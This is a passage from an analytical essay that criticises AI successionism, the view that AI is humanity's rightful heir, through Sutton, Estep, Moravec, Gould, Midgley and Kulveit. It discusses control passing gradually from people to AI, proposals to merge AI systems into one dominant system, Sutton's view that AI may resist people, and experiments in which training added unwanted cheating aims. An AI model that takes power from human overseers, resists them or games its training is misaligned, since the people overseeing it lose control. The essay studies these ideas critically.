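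The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of who is in charge, since an architect can decide what gets built without laying any bricks. A better test would be to plant known faults in an AI's work and measure what proportion human reviewers catch. If that proportion fell year after year while people kept approving nearly everything, control would be passing to AI in the way Estep describes.

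Estep assumes less than Sutton does, since in his account nobody has to understand intelligence and the AI does not have to compete for power. He also claims less, saying only that the transfer may become complete. Anthropic's delay shows that a company can still withhold training and computing power from its AI, but such a delay does not stop delegation inside the company.

Estep and Sutton both expect succession, but they want nearly opposite forms of it. Estep suggests that the most rational course might be to help the major AI systems merge into one worldwide system, which would end competition between them, while people also merge with AI. That system would be the kind of dominant power Sutton warns against.

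### Whether AI systems are our descendants

Estep compares companies and their maturing AI to parents and children. Moravec and Sutton base their case for welcoming succession on the same comparison. In a passage quoted in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Moravec calls future machines "ourselves in more potent form". In his 1999 book *Robot*, he concluded that humanity should give these offspring every advantage and bow out when it has nothing more to contribute. Sutton told IBM that people guide and teach their children but don't treat them as machines to control, and that the same will be true of AI. He thinks AI will learn to live alongside people if it is raised in an atmosphere of trust, but may resist them if it is treated as an enemy.

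Something could be a descendant of people, in a sense that matters here, because they caused it to exist, because it resembles them, because it shares their values, or because they raised it. The table applies these four criteria to some difficult cases.

| Case | Did people cause it to exist? | Does it resemble them? | Does it share their values? | Did they bring it up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adopted child | Yes, but not the adoptive parents | Yes, as a human being | Usually, in large part | Yes |
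| Cane toads in Australia | People brought their ancestors there in 1935 | No | No | No |
| A machine that inherits nothing we value | Yes | Perhaps in intelligence | No | Perhaps, without effect |
| A language model | Yes | In its use of language | Disputed | Partly, through training on feedback |

Adoptive parents did not bring their child into existence, yet the child is fully theirs in matters of love and inheritance. Australia would have no wild cane toads if people had not released them to eat beetles in the sugar cane, but nobody thinks Australians should step aside for the toads. Causing something to exist is therefore neither necessary nor enough to make it our heir.

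A good upbringing wouldn't be enough to make an AI treat people well. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest. The chick is raised with care but lacks the dispositions that would make it treat its foster family well. Human babies respond to kindness partly because they are born ready to become attached to people, and an AI would need something with the same effect.

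That leaves shared values, and Patel's objection to Sutton shows why they matter. The Nazis were human, he said, but people would rightly worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. Sutton asked whether any values are universal, and pointed out that children always develop values that seem strange to their grandparents. Patel agreed that parents cannot settle everything, but said they can still teach honesty and a refusal to do harm. Sutton's point is a good argument against demanding that AI share every human opinion. But it does not apply to a machine that keeps none of the concerns people have in common, because children who reject their parents' politics still feel pain, make friends and usually want their parents to live.

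Estep offers the best defence of the family comparison. He considers language models already largely aligned with actual human values because they learn from an enormous record of human thought. But that record includes cruelty as well as kindness, and the experiments on cheating described earlier show that training can add aims nobody wanted. Sutton can't easily use this defence, because he wants to replace language models with an agent whose mind, as he put it at MIT, "contains nothing specific to the world, and learns from experience". Such an agent would inherit less from people than today's chatbots do, so his claim of kinship would rest almost entirely on upbringing.

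### Gould and Midgley on progress

The family comparison owes much of its appeal to the preceding account of history, in which AI is the latest step in a long ascent. Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist at Harvard, spent much of his career arguing that evolution has no such direction. In *Wonderful Life* (1989) he claimed that if the history of life were rerun from the early animals of the Cambrian period, small accidents would lead to a different world, very probably one without people.

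In *Full House* (1996), Gould explained why complexity can increase without anything driving it. Life began about as simple as it can be, so it could spread only toward greater complexity. In a simple model, 1,000 lineages start at the minimum level of complexity. At each step, every lineage has an even chance of moving up or down one level, but it stays put if it would fall below the minimum. After 100 steps, the average is about 7.5 levels above the start, and the most complex lineage has probably climbed 30 or more. The most common level is still the minimum. Gould pointed out that bacteria, similarly, remain the most common form of life on Earth.

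Dawkins replied in a 1997 review that Gould had chosen a poor definition of progress, and that lineages do get better at what they do. Predators and prey, for example, drive each other to become faster over millions of years. This is true, but each lineage gets better only at its own way of life. The biologist Simon Conway Morris answered the argument that evolution depends on accidents by pointing to features that evolved many times. Intelligence seems to have arisen separately in apes, crows and octopuses. If so, intelligent life might have appeared in most reruns of evolution.

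Successor accounts could still hold even if much of this criticism is correct. They require only that the most complex lineage keeps advancing, which happens even in Gould's model. People are also deliberately making AI more capable, so its progress does not depend on a trend in nature. But whether that progress continues then depends on what people keep funding and permitting, and three billion years of evolution do not guarantee it.

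The British philosopher Mary Midgley objected that such stories turn a history into a ranking. In *Evolution as a Religion* (1985) she criticised what she called the escalator fallacy, the belief that evolution carries life steadily upwards and will continue to do so. One of her examples was the biologist William Day, who foresaw a new species, Omega man, that might arise with the help of "mechanical amplification". Darwin's theory describes a branching bush with no top. Anyone who describes evolution as an ascent has to choose what counts as higher, and that choice reflects their own values. Moravec chose speed, Tegmark flexibility and Sutton design, all of which engineers admire, but a writer who cared most about affection might rank elephants above software.

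A successionist could accept all this and argue directly that intelligence is valuable wherever it occurs. Midgley's criticism doesn't refute that claim, but it means successionists can't use evolution to support it.

### From what happens to what ought to happen

David Hume noticed in the eighteenth century that writers on morality move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step. Sutton does this when he suggests that people should embrace AI if the universe was bound to produce it. The sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable, but the fact that this is inevitable doesn't mean people should welcome it. Effective accelerationism, a movement in favour of the fastest possible technological change, has a similar problem. In a passage quoted in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, its founder argues that the universe favours matter that captures more energy and turns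 it into entropy, and that people should help. A forest fire is also very good at turning energy into entropy, but it doesn't follow that people should help it spread.

A sensible practical reply is that people have no duty to prevent what they cannot prevent, and should spend their effort on making it go well. This is a reason to prepare for succession, as people prepare for old age, but it doesn't make succession desirable. The argument is also weaker the more one doubts Sutton's four steps.

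A better reply supplies the missing value judgment. Torres quotes the news site Vox, which defines AI successionists as people who think that AI systems could become our moral superiors, so it would be wrong to keep them down. This argument does not depend on evolution and deserves a serious answer. It needs evidence that AI systems would have experiences, or something else that makes their lives matter, and high intelligence alone does not establish this. If their lives did matter, people would have strong reasons to treat them well and share resources with them, but no reason to disappear, just as nobody loses the right to live by meeting a wiser person.

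Sutton told Patel it was very important that change be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". By that standard, a succession that most people did not want would be wrong, even if the successors were highly capable. He could answer that people may come to accept AI gradually, each choosing to rely on it a little more. But millions of small choices, like the delegation Estep describes, can produce a result that nobody chose.

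### Why the story appeals to AI researchers

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher at Charles University in Prague, asked in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) why such ideas spread, setting aside whether they are true. He thinks they relieve a painful conflict. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster, but they want to think of themselves as good. They may feel sad that machines could make human achievements pointless, yet they have learned from history that technology usually improves life. Believing that AI is humanity's rightful heir resolves these tensions, because it lets them see themselves as heroes on the winning side of history and expect the future to turn out well.

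Kulveit borrows the idea of memes, which has largely fallen out of use as a general theory, but his explanation requires only that some ideas spread better than others. But other beliefs relieve the same conflict, and he lists some of them, such as the belief that it is better for responsible people to build AI first. Relief doesn't explain why anyone would choose succession in particular. It also doesn't explain where the story came from, since Butler told it in 1863 without building anything. Researchers could test Kulveit's idea by surveying people before and after they join AI companies. If he is right, sympathy for succession should grow after they join, and grow most among those who believe the risks are high.

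Historians and scholars of religion trace this story to older religious ideas. Robert Geraci argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil repeat the pattern of Jewish and Christian visions of the end of the world, in which a flawed world gives way to a perfect one and the faithful receive new bodies. Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) also connects today's hopes of escaping the body with Moravec and Kurzweil. Borrowing from a religious pattern would explain why the story feels familiar even to people who do not believe in God.

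Status may also encourage people to sound bolder than they are. Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of a podcast interview about Silicon Valley reports that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label there, and that people admire founders who promise to automate all human labour. Outright successionism did not seem common to Teslo, who had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks. She more often met people who wanted humanity to survive but would hand its future to a benevolent AI.

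Critics of AI have motives too. Sutton said in Shanghai that fear of AI is "stoked by certain organizations and people that benefit from it", according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. If a motive were enough to refute a belief, these accusations would refute the case for caution, just as Kulveit's explanation would refute successionism.

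Motive matters when someone asks to be trusted. If the staff of an AI company announced that their products deserved to inherit the world, the public would have good reason to discount their confidence, because people tend to favor what they have made. Sutton's claim that no authority can hold back every developer doesn't require that kind of trust, because anyone can check it against what companies and governments do.
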